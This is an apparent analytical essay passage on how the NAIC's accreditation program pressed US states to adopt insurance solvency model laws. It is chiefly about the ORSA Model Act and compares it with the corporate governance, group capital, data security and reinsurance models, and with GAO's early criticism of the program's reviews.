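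Velella responded with a bill to let New York retaliate against any state that enforced the sanction, and he questioned why New York should keep contributing to the NAIC. The suspension lasted more than sixteen years. By March 2007, New York was the only state without accreditation, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NCOIL Leader Hits State Accreditation Program* (2007).

It is unclear whether other states ever refused New York's examinations, and they had little reason to distrust them. The NAIC itself told a House committee in 1993 that New York had "an excellent department" that did "a superb job" of protecting consumers. Examiners from accredited states could also join New York's examinations of large companies, which would have made the reports acceptable.

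There is also little sign that insurers left New York in large numbers. NAIC's *State Insurance Regulation* (2025) ranks New York first in the number of insurers based in the state, using 2024 data. This is weak evidence, because the data come from fifteen years after the dispute ended and cannot show which insurers left in the 1990s. New York's large market also gives insurers reasons to be there that a smaller state could not offer. Still, the two consequences that were supposed to worry the legislature, repeat examinations and departing companies, do not seem to have hurt New York enough to make the legislature change its mind quickly.

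New York eventually complied. PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reported that the NAIC accredited the state that September, after it had passed a law on risk-based capital, which raises the minimum capital an insurer must hold as its risks increase. Eric Dinallo, the superintendent who began the effort, had named the lack of such a law as a key reason the state was not accredited and predicted accreditation once the law was in place. His account ties the law directly to accreditation, but it does not show how many legislators voted for the bill for that reason, and a rule linking capital to risk has merits of its own.

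The NAIC gave way in a dispute with Vermont, which regulated risk retention groups under its rules for captive insurers. The NAIC wanted the state to treat the groups as property and casualty companies, and refused to accredit it. After two trade associations threatened to sue over the refusal, the NAIC suspended the requirement, and Vermont became accredited in September 1995.

Insurance Journal (2001) reported that Washington had lost accreditation in 1999 because its insurance department lacked the staff, training and management to supervise insurers properly. Deborah Senn, the commissioner at the time, blamed the legislature. Her successor, Mike Kreidler, took office in January 2001, called regaining accreditation the top priority, and had it back by June. The case shows how much a commissioner can care about accreditation, but it isn't evidence that accreditation influences legislators,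 because no model law was at issue.

Tennessee's suspension in 2000 is a poor test of the penalty because it came after the fraud, and the scandal gave the state plenty of reason to act anyway. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that the new commissioner, Anne Pope, was already introducing anti-fraud measures.

### Whether a rarely used penalty still deters

Every state is now accredited, which may be because the threat of losing accreditation works or because the NAIC avoids carrying it out. The concession to Vermont and the looser standards of 1996 support the second explanation, as do some of the committee's early decisions. At the March 1993 meeting where it suspended New York's accreditation, the committee also considered withdrawing Florida's and Wisconsin's but left both in place. GAO could not determine why, because the NAIC did not let it attend the meeting and said that no minutes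 existed.

Harkavy describes similar leniency toward Texas, which had also failed to enact a required model law. Texas kept its accreditation after its commissioner, Robert Hunter, promised the committee that he would seek passage in the next session. Harkavy sees the contrast with New York as evidence that the committee treated states arbitrarily. The committee could equally have been drawing a sensible distinction between a state that was late and one whose own committee chair had openly refused, but this is hard to check because its meetings were closed.

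There is some direct evidence that the threat of losing accreditation deters states from rejecting NAIC standards. According to Harkavy, a Delaware regulator argued that the state's well-developed corporate law made the NAIC's governance standards unnecessary there, but Delaware still felt pressure to adopt them because it feared that accredited states would discriminate against its insurers. Harkavy opposes the program and reports the story secondhand. If the account is accurate, Delaware complied against its own judgment even though it faced no imminent suspension.

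Lobbyists can also use the threat of lost accreditation against a law they dislike, without the NAIC having to make the threat itself. In 2007 Florida set up an office to reduce the collateral that foreign reinsurers had to post. PropertyCasualty360 reported that Mike Koziol, a lawyer for an insurers' association, suggested the move could jeopardize Florida's accreditation.

A weak penalty may be enough to get most solvency laws passed, because legislators risk little by voting for them. Few voters have a view on reinsurance intermediaries. If the commissioner wants the bill and local insurers accept it, there may be no opposition, and even a small chance of repeat examinations is a reason to vote yes. In New York, however, an opponent had the power to keep a bill in committee.

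## How the ORSA Model Act spread through the states

Any explanation of how the ORSA Model Act spread has to account for both New York and North Carolina. New York went without accreditation for more than sixteen years, yet it was among the first states to enact the act. It did so by April 2014, before accreditation required it. North Carolina did not enact the act until July 2017, less than six months before the accreditation deadline. According to the official summary of its law, the purpose was to keep the state's accreditation.

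### From model act to accreditation standard

In November 2011 the NAIC voted to add ORSA to American insurance regulation, and in March 2012 it adopted the guidance manual. An NAIC committee approved the model act on September 6, 2012, and the full membership adopted it six days later. PropertyCasualty360 (2012) reported that the NAIC expected all states to aim for the same effective date, January 1, 2015. *NAIC Report* (Campbell, Groll and colleagues, 2014), a memorandum for clients of the law firm Willkie, describes a 2013 pilot in which 22 insurers volunteered to submit confidential summaries for regulators to review.

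The 2015 date was only a target, although the NAIC's ORSA web page describes the model act as going "into effect" that day. Insurers filed the first reports that year, and regulators began reviewing them in 2016.

The accreditation deadline came later, and sources disagree on the date. According to the NAIC's page, the act became an accreditation standard in 2017, while NAMIC says all states had to enact it by January 1, 2018. The later date is almost certainly right. The Federal Insurance Office's *Annual Report on the Insurance Industry* (2017) lists the requirements that the NAIC added to the standards on January 1, 2017, which concern risk retention groups, risk-based capital and insurers in hazardous financial condition, but not ORSA. North Carolina also still had no ORSA law in the first half of 2017, yet it was fully accredited that July, as was every other state. The NAIC may have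 used "2017" loosely to mean the last year in which legislatures could act.

The 2018 date also indicates when the NAIC voted, because a standard takes effect only after a two-year wait. For example, according to NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary Agenda* (2017), the F Committee adopted a corporate governance disclosure standard in December 2017, to take effect on January 1, 2020. Counting back from January 1, 2018 suggests that the ORSA proposal reached the F Committee in spring 2013, went out for comment during 2014, and received its final votes from the committee and the full membership in the second half of 2015.

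The known details of the NAIC's 2015 meetings fit this reconstruction. Seven trade associations appeared before the F Committee on August 15 to discuss the confidentiality of ORSA reports, according to Duane Morris' *NAIC Summer 2015 Meeting* (2015). Willkie's *NAIC Report* (2015) on the fall meeting that November also covered ORSA's place in accreditation. A legislature that passed the act before that meeting acted ahead of any final decision to require it.

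### How many states had acted, and when

In April 2014 Campbell and colleagues named 12 states that had adopted the act. Four were in New England (Maine, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Vermont), and the others were New York, Pennsylvania, Virginia, Tennessee, Indiana, Iowa, Wyoming and California. Legislators had introduced bills in ten more. An NAIC survey that spring found fewer adoptions, but only 43 jurisdictions answered it. Eight of them had adopted the model, 18 intended to adopt it, two intended to adopt it with revisions, and 15 were undecided.

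Texas and Washington were among the ten states with bills, but neither enacted one until 2015. Washington's law, in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 48.05A.015 Risk management framework required* (2015), took effect at the start of 2016. The Texas governor signed that state's version on May 19, 2015. About 20 states had already acted, according to Locke Lord's *Texas Enacts Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Requirements for Texas Insurers*.

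| Date | Event | States with an ORSA act |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Ten more states have bills | 12 |
| January 1, 2015 | NAIC's target date for all states | Between 12 and about 20 |
| May 19, 2015 | Texas enacts | About 21 |
| Fall 2015 | Final NAIC vote on the standard (inferred from the calendar) | At least 21 or so |
| March 18, 2016 | Colorado enacts | Rising, no firm total |
| July 20, 2017 | North Carolina's act becomes law | Rising, no firm total |
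| January 1, 2018 | The standard takes effect | Every accredited state needs one |

Probably no more than 12 states had the act at the end of 2013. The NAIC had hoped that every state would have it by the end of 2014, but about 20 at most did. The NAIC's usual goal is a majority of states within three years, which meant 26 by September 2015. It was about five short in May, and whether it reached 26 depends on how many governors signed bills that summer. The Colorado and North Carolina acts show that states were still joining, but not how many had the act at the end of 2015, 2016 or 2017.

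The Texas signing came about 32 months after the NAIC adopted the act and about 32 months before the accreditation deadline. Some 21 states acted in the first period. If all fifty states had the act by the deadline, the other 29 acted in the second, a somewhat faster pace.

It is more unusual that the pace did not fall. The states keenest on a law tend to pass it first, so adoption would normally slow as the remaining states became more reluctant. The deadline is an obvious possible explanation. But some of the 15 jurisdictions that were undecided in 2014 may have had no objection to the act and just not have acted yet. The calculation also assumes that no jurisdiction missed the deadline.

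### Early and late adopters

The act could pass without an accreditation deadline, as it did in the first 12 states. New York is the most striking of them because it had a long dispute with the NAIC over earlier model laws. In the same months that New York adopted the act, its superintendent, Benjamin Lawsky, was also publicly attacking the NAIC's new method for calculating life insurers' reserves and announcing the state's own formula.

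Texas acted later but still before the final vote. Its legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so it could have waited until 2017 to pass the act and still met the deadline.

The expectation of an accreditation deadline may still have influenced some of these early states, although the deadline itself could not have. By the time Texas acted, the proposed standard would have been through its year of public comment if it followed the normal calendar. Even in 2013, an insurance commissioner could have guessed that the NAIC's accreditation standards would come to include a solvency law it had just adopted for the whole country. A commissioner who expected this had reason to ask for the bill early, to leave time to try again if it failed.

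The states that adopted the act later linked it explicitly to accreditation. The title of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 16-029* (2016) describes the bill's changes as "necessary to maintain accreditation" with the NAIC and its ORSA law as "substantially similar" to the model, which is the wording of the accreditation test. Colorado acted more than 21 months before the deadline, so it was in no immediate danger of losing accreditation. The bill also let the commissioner issue subpoenas and question witnesses under oath when an insurer disobeys an order for information about its affiliates, which the NAIC also required.

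North Carolina's law came closer to the deadline. According to the General Assembly's official summary, *H383* (2017), the act amends the state's insurance laws to comply with the NAIC and to let the insurance department keep its accreditation. The ORSA part took effect on January 1, 2018, the same day as the accreditation standard. The legislature probably chose that date to match the standard, although January 1 is a common starting date for new laws.

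The North Carolina act also created a certification program for foreign reinsurers, which started a year later, and required the department to write rules on annuity sales that follow another NAIC model. The annuity rules protect customers from unsuitable products and have little to do with an insurer's solvency, but the summary gives the same purpose for the whole act. Accreditation may therefore help a commissioner pass more than the standards require, because few legislators will check which parts of a technical bill the NAIC insists on.

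In both states, the bill's supporters put accreditation, rather than the merits of risk assessment, at the top of the bill, in its title or summary, though this does not prove what moved the legislators who voted. The insurance press was making the same argument to companies. In February 2017, PropertyCasualty360 (2017) named the ORSA act among the significant recent model laws and warned that losing accreditation would bring duplicate examinations and be a "black eye" for the state.

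### How uniform the states were by 2018

Nearly every state had probably adopted the ORSA Model Act by 2018, as is usually claimed, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

The best evidence that every state has adopted the act or something substantially similar is that all fifty are accredited today, and accreditation has required it since January 1, 2018. This doesn't show that every state had its law in place on that date. The F Committee renewed the accreditation of Alaska, Missouri and Texas on December 1, 2017, a month before the ORSA standard took effect, and their next full reviews on the five-year cycle would have come in about 2022. The annual updates should have revealed a missing statute much sooner, but the committee has given states extra time when they promised to act.

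On its ORSA page, last updated in February 2023, the NAIC says that "a majority of states" have enacted the act and estimates the number of reports "once all states have adopted" it. The NAIC probably wrote this passage years earlier and never revised it. Any state still without the law in 2023 would have been failing an accreditation standard for the five years since the deadline.

A status report that the NAIC prepared in November 2017 doesn't settle the question either. It lists 19 states as having adopted the corporate governance act and 41 as having adopted the 2011 reinsurance amendments, but it leaves out ORSA. The NAIC may have left it out because it considered ORSA's adoption complete. But the report also leaves out a 2014 change to the NAIC's audit rules that was not yet an accreditation standard, so ORSA's absence may mean nothing.

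The NAIC also publishes maps of which states have acted on each model, but these are easy to misread. The ORSA map from the NAIC (2020) covers "state action or pending state action addressing the topic of the model", so a state can be on the map because of a bill that has not passed. The NAIC adds that the map is not a judgment on whether a law contains all the model's elements or meets the accreditation standard. The map can show that a state has taken up the subject, and a blank state is one where the NAIC knew of no action. Determining whether two states on the map have the same law requires comparing their statutes.

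The IMF's *United States Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2020) found differences between states that mattered in practice. Among the four states IMF staff visited, one received an ORSA report as early as March 1, while another allowed filing as late as December 1. The staff also found that some states might hesitate to share reports with others because they had adopted different confidentiality language. A regulator who cannot get a report from another state has to ask the insurer for it, and having a lead state was partly meant to avoid such duplication. By 2020 the states' ORSA laws were similar enough to meet the accreditation standard, but differences in wording could still hinder cooperation.

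### What else favored the act

The NAIC had several reasons for wanting an ORSA law that were unrelated to accreditation, including international standards. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets those standards, has a core principle on how insurers manage risk for solvency purposes, and the IMF periodically assesses the United States against the association's core principles. In 2015, the IMF judged that the country fully observed eight of them, largely observed 13 and partly observed five. A poor assessment can embarrass American regulators, but the IMF cannot make a state legislature act.

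European recognition offered a more tangible benefit. The EU can treat another country's supervision as equivalent to its own under Solvency II, its rules for insurers' solvency, which spares international groups some duplicate regulation. When the NAIC adopted the model act, it believed the law would help American regulation qualify as equivalent, according to Mondaq. At that point no foreign regulator had agreed to accept a report in the American format. In November 2015 the Treasury and the US Trade Representative told Congress that they would negotiate with the EU over equivalence and reinsurance, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *NAIC Report*. They had concluded an agreement by September 2017, so recognition was still a hope for most of the time that states were passing the act.

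State regulators were also worried about the federal government again. Campbell and colleagues write that a consistent theme of the NAIC's spring 2014 meeting was that its work had to go smoothly if it was to defend state regulation against federal and international bodies. Andrew Boron, the Illinois insurance director, warned members of "significant threats" from federal regulators.

All of this helps explain why commissioners wanted the act, but it explains less well why legislators voted for it. Wyoming was among the first 12 states to adopt it, and equivalence under Solvency II probably didn't matter much to legislators there. These benefits would also have gone to the whole country, or to insurers with business in Europe, so any one legislature could have left it to other states to pass the act.

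It probably mattered more to state legislators that the act required little of most insurers. Because of the size thresholds, the NAIC expected only about 300 reports a year, an average of six per state. In many states the bill must have affected only a handful of companies, all large enough to have risk managers already. The penalties were also mild. Under Colorado's version, an insurer that files late without good reason pays $200 a day, up to $25,000. For a company with $500 million in annual premiums, that maximum is 0.005% of premium income.

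Each new state also added less work for insurers than the one before. Colorado's act lets an insurer submit a substantially similar report that it or another company in its group has already filed with another state or a foreign regulator. Once California, New York and Pennsylvania required reports, a large group with insurers in all three had little to gain by fighting the same bill in a fourth state.

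Insurers worried mainly that the reports would become public, since they describe a company's business plans and weaknesses. The model act largely addressed this worry, and two large trade associations, the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America and the American Insurance Association, supported its confidentiality provisions, according to Mondaq. The worry returned as states began to pass their own versions. *NAIC Report* (Campbell, Groll and colleagues, 2015) lists confidentiality among the concerns still being raised at the accreditation committee that summer. The concern makes sense because regulators share the reports across states, so one weak statute could expose a report that every other state protects.

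This gave the industry its own reason to want identical laws. NAMIC's promise not to oppose faithful copies also depended on each company being free to describe its risk management in its own way instead of following a set format. A legislator who lowered the thresholds or opened the reports to the public would lose that assurance. Soon after the NAIC adopted the act, Thomas Whittaker reported concerns that states would not apply it uniformly. Insurers and the accreditation program were both pushing legislatures toward uniformity, at least in the wording of the laws.

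## How other insurance model laws fared under different pressures

The ORSA act had many advantages besides accreditation, so its spread alone can't show how much accreditation mattered. Comparing it with other NAIC models can help, because some became accreditation standards, others did not, and a few also had a federal deadline. The NAIC usually counts "jurisdictions", which can include the District of Columbia and the territories as well as states.

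### Corporate governance disclosures

The closest thing to a test of accreditation alone is the Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Model Act, which the NAIC adopted in late 2014. It requires insurers to describe each year how their boards and senior managers work and oversee the company's main risks.

This act faced more obstacles than ORSA did. Every insurer has to file, however small. Paul Tetrault, a lawyer for the mutual insurers' association NAMIC, wrote in PropertyCasualty360 that industry groups had persuaded the NAIC to drop a template for scoring companies' governance, but he still considered the filing a significant new burden. According to Illinois Lawyer Now, at least one regulator told the F Committee that the act would cost insurers a good deal and add little or no protection for consumers.

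Eleven states had adopted the act by the end of 2016. In August 2017, the F Committee postponed making it an accreditation standard. The law firm Sidley reported that, according to committee members, legislators were waiting to see whether a pending agreement between the United States and the European Union would add governance requirements. The committee approved the standard that December, after the two sides had signed the agreement, with an effective date of January 1, 2020. At the time of the approval, 19 states had adopted the act, by the NAIC's count.

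In October 2018, Pennsylvania became the 26th state to adopt the Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure requirement (Romano and Schmoyer, 2018, *Pennsylvania adopts Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure (CGAD) filing requirement*). The first 26 states took almost four years, and the other 24 took about 14 more months if they met the deadline. Nearly half the states seem to have left the bill until the last minute, though Tetrault had expected most commissioners to avoid doing so. The papers accompanying the District of Columbia's *B23-0977*, a bill from the council's 2019–2020 session, describe its passage as a requirement for keeping accreditation.

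The governance act spread almost as fast as ORSA, even though it put new paperwork on every insurer and some regulators thought it unnecessary, while ORSA affected only a few large companies. About 21 states had adopted ORSA after 32 months, and 19 had adopted the governance act after about 36. Illinois Lawyer Now nevertheless called the act's progress slow compared with the NAIC's other reforms after the financial crisis. Accreditation now requires states to adopt both laws.

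### Two amendments to the same act

The NAIC's model act on insurance holding companies, which the NAIC amended twice within a year, is a better comparison. The December 2020 amendments added the group capital calculation and the liquidity stress test. The August 2021 amendments give the official who takes over a failed insurer authority over affiliates that provide it with essential services, so that those services continue.

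Both sets of amendments changed the same statute, went to the same legislatures and, according to a February 2025 NAIC brief, had the industry's support. But only the 2020 amendments became an accreditation standard, effective January 2026.

In February 2025, 35 jurisdictions had the group capital amendments and 19 had the receivership amendments. By March 9, 2026, those counts had risen to 49 and 28, according to NAIC (2026). Accreditation may not explain all of the 21-jurisdiction gap.

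The group capital amendments are eight months older than the receivership amendments, which makes the comparison uneven. The receivership amendments gained nine jurisdictions in the 13 months between the two counts. Eight more months at that pace would bring them to about 34 jurisdictions and shrink the gap to 15.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because the required amendments probably helped the optional ones pass. Of the 19 jurisdictions with the receivership provisions in February 2025, 17 also had the group capital provisions. A legislature that is already amending an act to make a change it needs can add a second change with little extra work. States that had already amended their acts were less likely to do so again. Foley & Lardner's *States Adopt NAIC Liquidity Stress Test Updates* (2022) lists 22 states that had the 2020 amendments by August 2022, and 12 of them still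 lacked the receivership provisions in February 2025. Some had presumably passed their bills before the NAIC finished the receivership text.

The bigger complication is that the agreement with the EU also called for a group capital calculation by November 2022. The law firm Foley & Lardner considered this one reason states were acting. The group capital amendments therefore had two deadlines, about three years apart, and the pace of adoption changed around both.

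- From December 2020 to August 2022, as the European deadline approached, 22 states acted, or 1.1 a month.
- From August 2022 to February 2025, 13 more acted, or 0.4 a month.
- From February 2025 to March 2026, around the accreditation deadline, 14 more jurisdictions acted, or 1.1 a month.

States with affected insurance groups had strong reason to act in the first period. Those that had not acted by 2025 probably had little at stake in Europe, so accreditation is the most likely cause of the second burst of adoptions. The first burst is harder to interpret because it would also include the states that most wanted the amendments anyway.

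(These figures leave out one NAIC report. The implementation report attached to NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2024) gives only 14 jurisdictions for the group capital amendments. This is almost certainly an error, because all 22 states on Foley & Lardner's 2022 list reappear on the NAIC's own list for 2025.)

The accreditation deadline didn't bring every jurisdiction into compliance on time. At least four of the 53 accredited jurisdictions seem to have lacked the amendments in March, more than two months after the standard took effect. The same may have happened with ORSA in 2018.

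### Models without accreditation

On October 24, 2017, the NAIC adopted the Insurance Data Security Model Law, which has never been an accreditation standard. It requires companies to run a security program based on their own risk assessments and to notify the commissioner of a breach within 72 hours. The law firm Wilson Elser noted that the model closely follows a rule New York issued earlier that year, and that a company complying with New York's rule also complies with the model.

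Seven states enacted the law in 2021, bringing the total to 18 by that October, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Navigating the maze of state cybersecurity regulations* (2021). So only 11 had enacted it in the first three years. By March 2026, more than eight years after the NAIC adopted the model, 28 states had enacted it.

The states were under some federal pressure even here. In 2017 the Treasury recommended that they adopt the model and that Congress legislate if their rules were not uniform within five years. Eversheds Sutherland thought this might speed adoption, but it had little visible effect. When the five years ended in 2022, the states' rules were still far from uniform. The Treasury could not commit Congress to act, and no state faced a penalty of its own for doing nothing.

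The states that did adopt the law changed it in ways that affect what a company must do after a breach. Faegre Drinker's *NAIC Insurance Data Security Model Law MDL668 Update* found that most require notice within three business days, while South Carolina allows 72 hours, Minnesota five business days and Michigan ten. Most also make the law the only data security standard for insurance licensees, but Connecticut and South Carolina do not. Silverstein's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* reports that, as late as December 2025, an NAIC working group described its work so far as trying to get states to apply the law more consistently. The group was by then proposing a single national portal for reporting breaches.

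The law may also have spread slowly because it covers nearly everyone with an insurance license, including agents and brokers, so more people had cause to object than with ORSA. But most other optional models have done worse. Among those the NAIC adopted in 2021, by March 2026 amendments on rebates to customers had reached 16 jurisdictions, amendments on annuity disclosures had reached five, and a model on insurance that mortgage lenders buy for borrowers' property had reached three. A 2022 model on pet insurance had also reached 16.

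A low number of adoptions doesn't always mean a model law has failed. No jurisdiction has adopted the 2023 amendments on mortgage guaranty insurance, but NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee* (2021) records that the working group drafting them intended them for the few states where such insurers are based, and any others that wanted to join.

About half the states have adopted the most successful optional statutes. Twenty-eight jurisdictions have adopted the data security law, and 28 have adopted the receivership amendments. By June 2017, 25 states had laws similar to a model on unclaimed life insurance benefits from the National Conference of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state legislators. The NAIC worked on its own model on the subject for more than three years, then gave up in August 2017 because its members could not agree.

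### Federal deadlines

Among these cases, states faced the strongest pressure over reinsurance. State regulators had traditionally made foreign reinsurers hold collateral in the United States for everything they might owe American insurers. The 2017 agreement with the EU gave the states 60 months to end this requirement for European reinsurers that met certain conditions. After that, the Federal Insurance Office could preempt a state's rule if it was inconsistent with the agreement and treated European companies worse than American ones. The NAIC's 2019 amendments were meant to make state rules consistent with the agreement.

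The office started reviewing state laws before the federal deadline. According to NCOIL (2021), it told regulators it would begin with the states whose insurers buy the most reinsurance and focus on differences from the model's text. The expedited accreditation standard took effect on September 1, 2022, also before the deadline, and the NAIC began enforcing it in January 2023.

Mondaq's *US NAIC Summer 2022 National Meeting Highlights* reported that the NAIC's reinsurance task force was optimistic that the states would finish in time. Complete adoption would then have taken about three years, faster than in any other case here. By contrast, the NAIC's 2011 amendments, which reduced the collateral requirement without ending it, had no federal deadline, and 41 states had adopted them after six years, in November 2017. The comparison slightly overstates the deadline's effect, since those 41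 states had already settled part of the argument over collateral before the 2019 amendments.

The effects of accreditation and preemption cannot be separated in this case, because Hawaii's legislature relied on both. Its 2022 bill, *Relating to Credit for Reinsurance*, opens with a finding that accreditation standards require the amendments. *Act 28*, which became law that year, cites the risk of federal preemption.

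Preemption may have been the stronger of the two pressures, because it left a legislature with nothing to gain by holding out. A state that defied the agreement with the EU would have lost its collateral rule anyway, whereas a state that defies the NAIC can keep its own law if it accepts the consequences, as New York did for sixteen years.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, mainly a banking law, had used a different federal threat to make it easier for insurance agents to work across state lines. If a majority of states did not adopt uniform licensing laws or agree to accept each other's licenses within three years, a new national body would take over the licensing of agents who work in several states. The NAIC wrote a model licensing act in 2000, and enough states acted by the 2002 deadline to prevent the national body from being created.

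The threat of a national body got a majority of states to comply, which was all the federal law required. Once they had, the law put no more pressure on the rest, and a reluctant legislature could leave the work to others from the start. States could also accept each other's licenses without having the same law. Congress was apparently dissatisfied, because in 2015 it passed a law to create the national body after all.

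### Rules that commissioners can issue themselves

If legislatures are the main obstacle, a document that doesn't need their approval should spread quickly. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. In a bulletin, a state insurance department explains to companies how it interprets existing law. Commissioners can issue bulletins on their own authority, but bulletins do not generally have the force of law, according to an archived NAIC page.

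Twenty-five jurisdictions had adopted the AI bulletin by March 2026, after 27 months, whereas the data security law took more than three years to reach 18. But more than half of the NAIC's members had still not issued the bulletin, which required no vote and imposed no new law. The states had some reason to hurry. InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* quotes a regulator who warned that if the states were going to argue against federal AI rules, "we had better start doing something".

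The group capital amendments are even stronger evidence that legislatures are not always the slow part. They came with a model regulation, which insurance departments can normally issue once the statute is in place. In March 2026, 49 jurisdictions had the statute but only 32 had the regulation. Some departments may be relying on the statute or on established practice, which accreditation often allows, and others may be late.

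The NAIC's model regulation on annuity sales is the strongest counterexample to the view that accreditation is essential. The regulation protects customers from bad advice and isn't an accreditation standard. In 2020 the NAIC revised it to require agents to act in the customer's best interest, and by early March 2024, 49 states and territories had adopted the revision or had rules pending. Federal agencies had been writing their own rules on investment advice in the same period, which gave the states a reason to show that they were already regulating the subject adequately. States can evidently reach near-uniformity without accreditation, at least when commissioners can make most of the changes themselves and federal rules are a likely alternative.

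### What the comparison supports

The table puts these cases next to ORSA. "All, inferred" means that accreditation requires the law and all fifty states are accredited.

| Model | Year | Main pressure | After about three years | After about six years | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORSA act | 2012 | Accreditation from 2018 | About 21 | All, inferred | All, inferred |
| Corporate governance act | 2014 | Accreditation from 2020 | 19 | Nearly all, inferred | All, inferred |
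| Group capital amendments | 2020 | Accreditation from 2026; European capital rules for some groups | Between 22 and 35 | 49 (after five years and three months) | 49 (March 2026) |
| Receivership amendments | 2021 | None | 19 (after three and a half years) | Not yet reached | 28 (March 2026) |
| Data security law | 2017 | Treasury's call for Congress to act | 11 | Between 18 and 28 | 28 (March 2026) |
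| Reinsurance amendments | 2019 | Preemption from 2022 and accreditation | Close to all, as the NAIC expected | All, inferred | All, inferred |
| Agent licensing | 1999 | A national body unless a majority acted | A majority | No count | No count |
| Annuity sales regulation | 2020 | Competing federal rules | No count | Not yet reached at latest count | 49, including pending rules (March 2024) |
| AI bulletin | 2023 | None, but no legislature needed | 25 (after 27 months) | Not yet reached | 25 (March 2026) |

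Accreditation doesn't seem to increase adoption of a model law much in its first three years. By that point, about 20 states had adopted ORSA and about 20 had adopted the governance act, while 19 had adopted the receivership amendments after three and a half years with no accreditation requirement. Later, optional statutes tend to stall at around half the states or well below it, while states keep adopting the required ones, often with a rush just before the deadline. Accreditation seems to work more by getting the bill onto the calendar in states that had no strong view of it than by persuading states that the law is a good idea.

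The NAIC chooses which models become accreditation standards, and it might choose those that states were going to pass anyway, which would make accreditation look more effective than it is. The F Committee appears to consider how many states already have a law. It put off the governance act when few states had adopted it, and at least 21 states had adopted ORSA by the final vote. Solvency laws may also be easier to pass than other insurance laws. In 2016 the NAIC reported that five recent models from its financial committee had an average of seven enactments each, while five from its life insurance committee had three in total (ThinkAdvisor, *States Slow to Adopt NAIC Health Models*, 2016). The financial committee's models are the most likely to become standards, so either accreditation or the subject could explain the difference.

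But selection can't easily explain the group capital amendments. Their sponsors proposed them as a standard before knowing of any state that had passed them. Sidley's *Insurance Update* (2021) describes committee members still defending the idea of applying the calculation to every insurance group. Selection also doesn't explain why adoption of both the governance act and the group capital amendments sped up in the year before their accreditation deadlines, since laws that were going to pass anyway had no particular reason to pass then.

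Selection probably does matter in another way, because the NAIC rarely makes an accreditation standard of anything that voters care about or that a powerful industry would oppose relentlessly. These cases therefore show that accreditation can overcome inertia and mild reluctance. They are much weaker evidence of whether it can overcome determined opposition. The best evidence on that is still New York's long holdout.

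This gives a rough estimate of how much accreditation contributed to ORSA's adoption. At most, accreditation accounts for the 29 or so states that had not acted by May 2015, though some of those would surely have passed the act eventually. Comparing the group capital and receivership amendments suggests a smaller effect, of 15 to 21 jurisdictions. It seems reasonable to estimate that roughly 15 to 25 states had an ORSA law by 2018 because of accreditation. This estimate depends heavily on one pair of amendments, and European pressure may have widened the gap between them. It also leaves out any states that passed the act early because they expected the requirement.

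## What accreditation leaves uneven, and who objects to it

Counting the states that have enacted a model law measures only how uniform their statutes are. Two states with identical ORSA statutes can differ in how well they supervise insurers if one has actuaries who read each summary and question the insurer, while the other has a single analyst with a backlog. Even equally good departments can get different results, because other state decisions, such as how far insurers may raise premiums, also affect whether a company stays solvent.

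Accreditation makes the text of state laws more uniform than it makes supervision. In March 1992, according to figures GAO gave Congress, only 16 of 51 jurisdictions had the NAIC's model regulation on insurers in hazardous financial condition or something similar, and 32 had nothing on the subject. Every accredited state must now have the regulation or a substantially similar provision. For supervision, accreditation deliberately sets only a minimum. The NAIC explains in its 2026 pamphlet that "complete standardization" of practices may be neither practical nor desirable, because states differ in their staff, technology and insurers. None of the standards measures results, such as how many insurers fail or how much their policyholders lose.

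### GAO's look at the early reviews

In April 1992 GAO told a House subcommittee that the NAIC's review teams had interpreted general accreditation standards permissively. GAO staff had examined the working papers for the seven departments that the NAIC accredited in 1991. For example, one standard required a state to set a minimum level of capital for insurers, but the NAIC had told the teams to accept any minimum if the department could demand more from riskier companies. One accredited state required only $300,000 of capital and $300,000 of initial surplus from a life insurer of any size. Another had the required law on insurance holding companies, but its commissioner could waive nearly all of it.

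The teams were just as lenient about practice. One department, which Randall identifies as Wisconsin's, had not examined some of its largest insurers for eight to ten years, yet its team rated its examination resources better than "acceptable". Another department had no actuary for examinations and nobody who could evaluate an insurer's computer systems, but its use of specialists got the same rating.

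GAO also objected that the teams mostly checked whether a department had a power, and seldom checked whether the department used it. Six of the seven departments met some standards with laws or rules their states had only just enacted, and a law counted if it would take effect within six months. One team accepted a department's examination staffing despite a backlog, partly because the department had advertised seven jobs.

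The files rarely explained such decisions, so GAO asked the NAIC why it had made them. The NAIC replied that the eight-to-ten-year gap was not a big problem because the state analyzed insurers' financial filings well. It thought the department without specialists complied because its examiners would have asked for them if needed. The first answer is at least arguable, but the second would excuse any department whose examiners did not know they needed specialists. GAO concluded that accreditation was not yet a credible sign that a department regulated insurers adequately, although it acknowledged that the program had spread the NAIC's standards more widely.

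### What changed, and what later reviewers found

The NAIC has since dealt with several of the problems found in these early reviews. The five-year deadline for examinations, which it had adopted before GAO testified, took effect at the end of 1992. The capital standard now requires the NAIC's risk-based capital laws or something substantially similar, so a flat $300,000 would no longer be enough. Reviewers also have the lists of significant elements to guide them.

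Still, accredited departments could be thinly staffed. Randall draws on a 1998 *Wall Street Journal* profile of Indiana's department, which the NAIC had accredited in 1994. The department had a budget of about $4 million, or about 3% of the $140 million the state collected in taxes on insurance premiums. Over a decade, its staff had shrunk by a fifth while the number of insurers based in the state grew by almost 13%. It employed no actuaries. It received more than 21,000 consumer complaints between 1993 and 1997 and took one disciplinary action in response.

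The complaints concern how insurers treat customers, which regulators call market conduct. Accreditation has never covered it. In 1991, an NAIC subcommittee unanimously agreed to publish a draft paper proposing extensive market conduct standards, including fourteen model acts. North Dakota's commissioner, Earl Pomeroy, warned of an industry backlash, and the NAIC never adopted the standards. Randall concluded that accreditation had largely failed and served mainly to preserve state regulation. That seems too harsh about the program's effect on statutes, but reasonable for a department like Indiana's, which the program did little to help.

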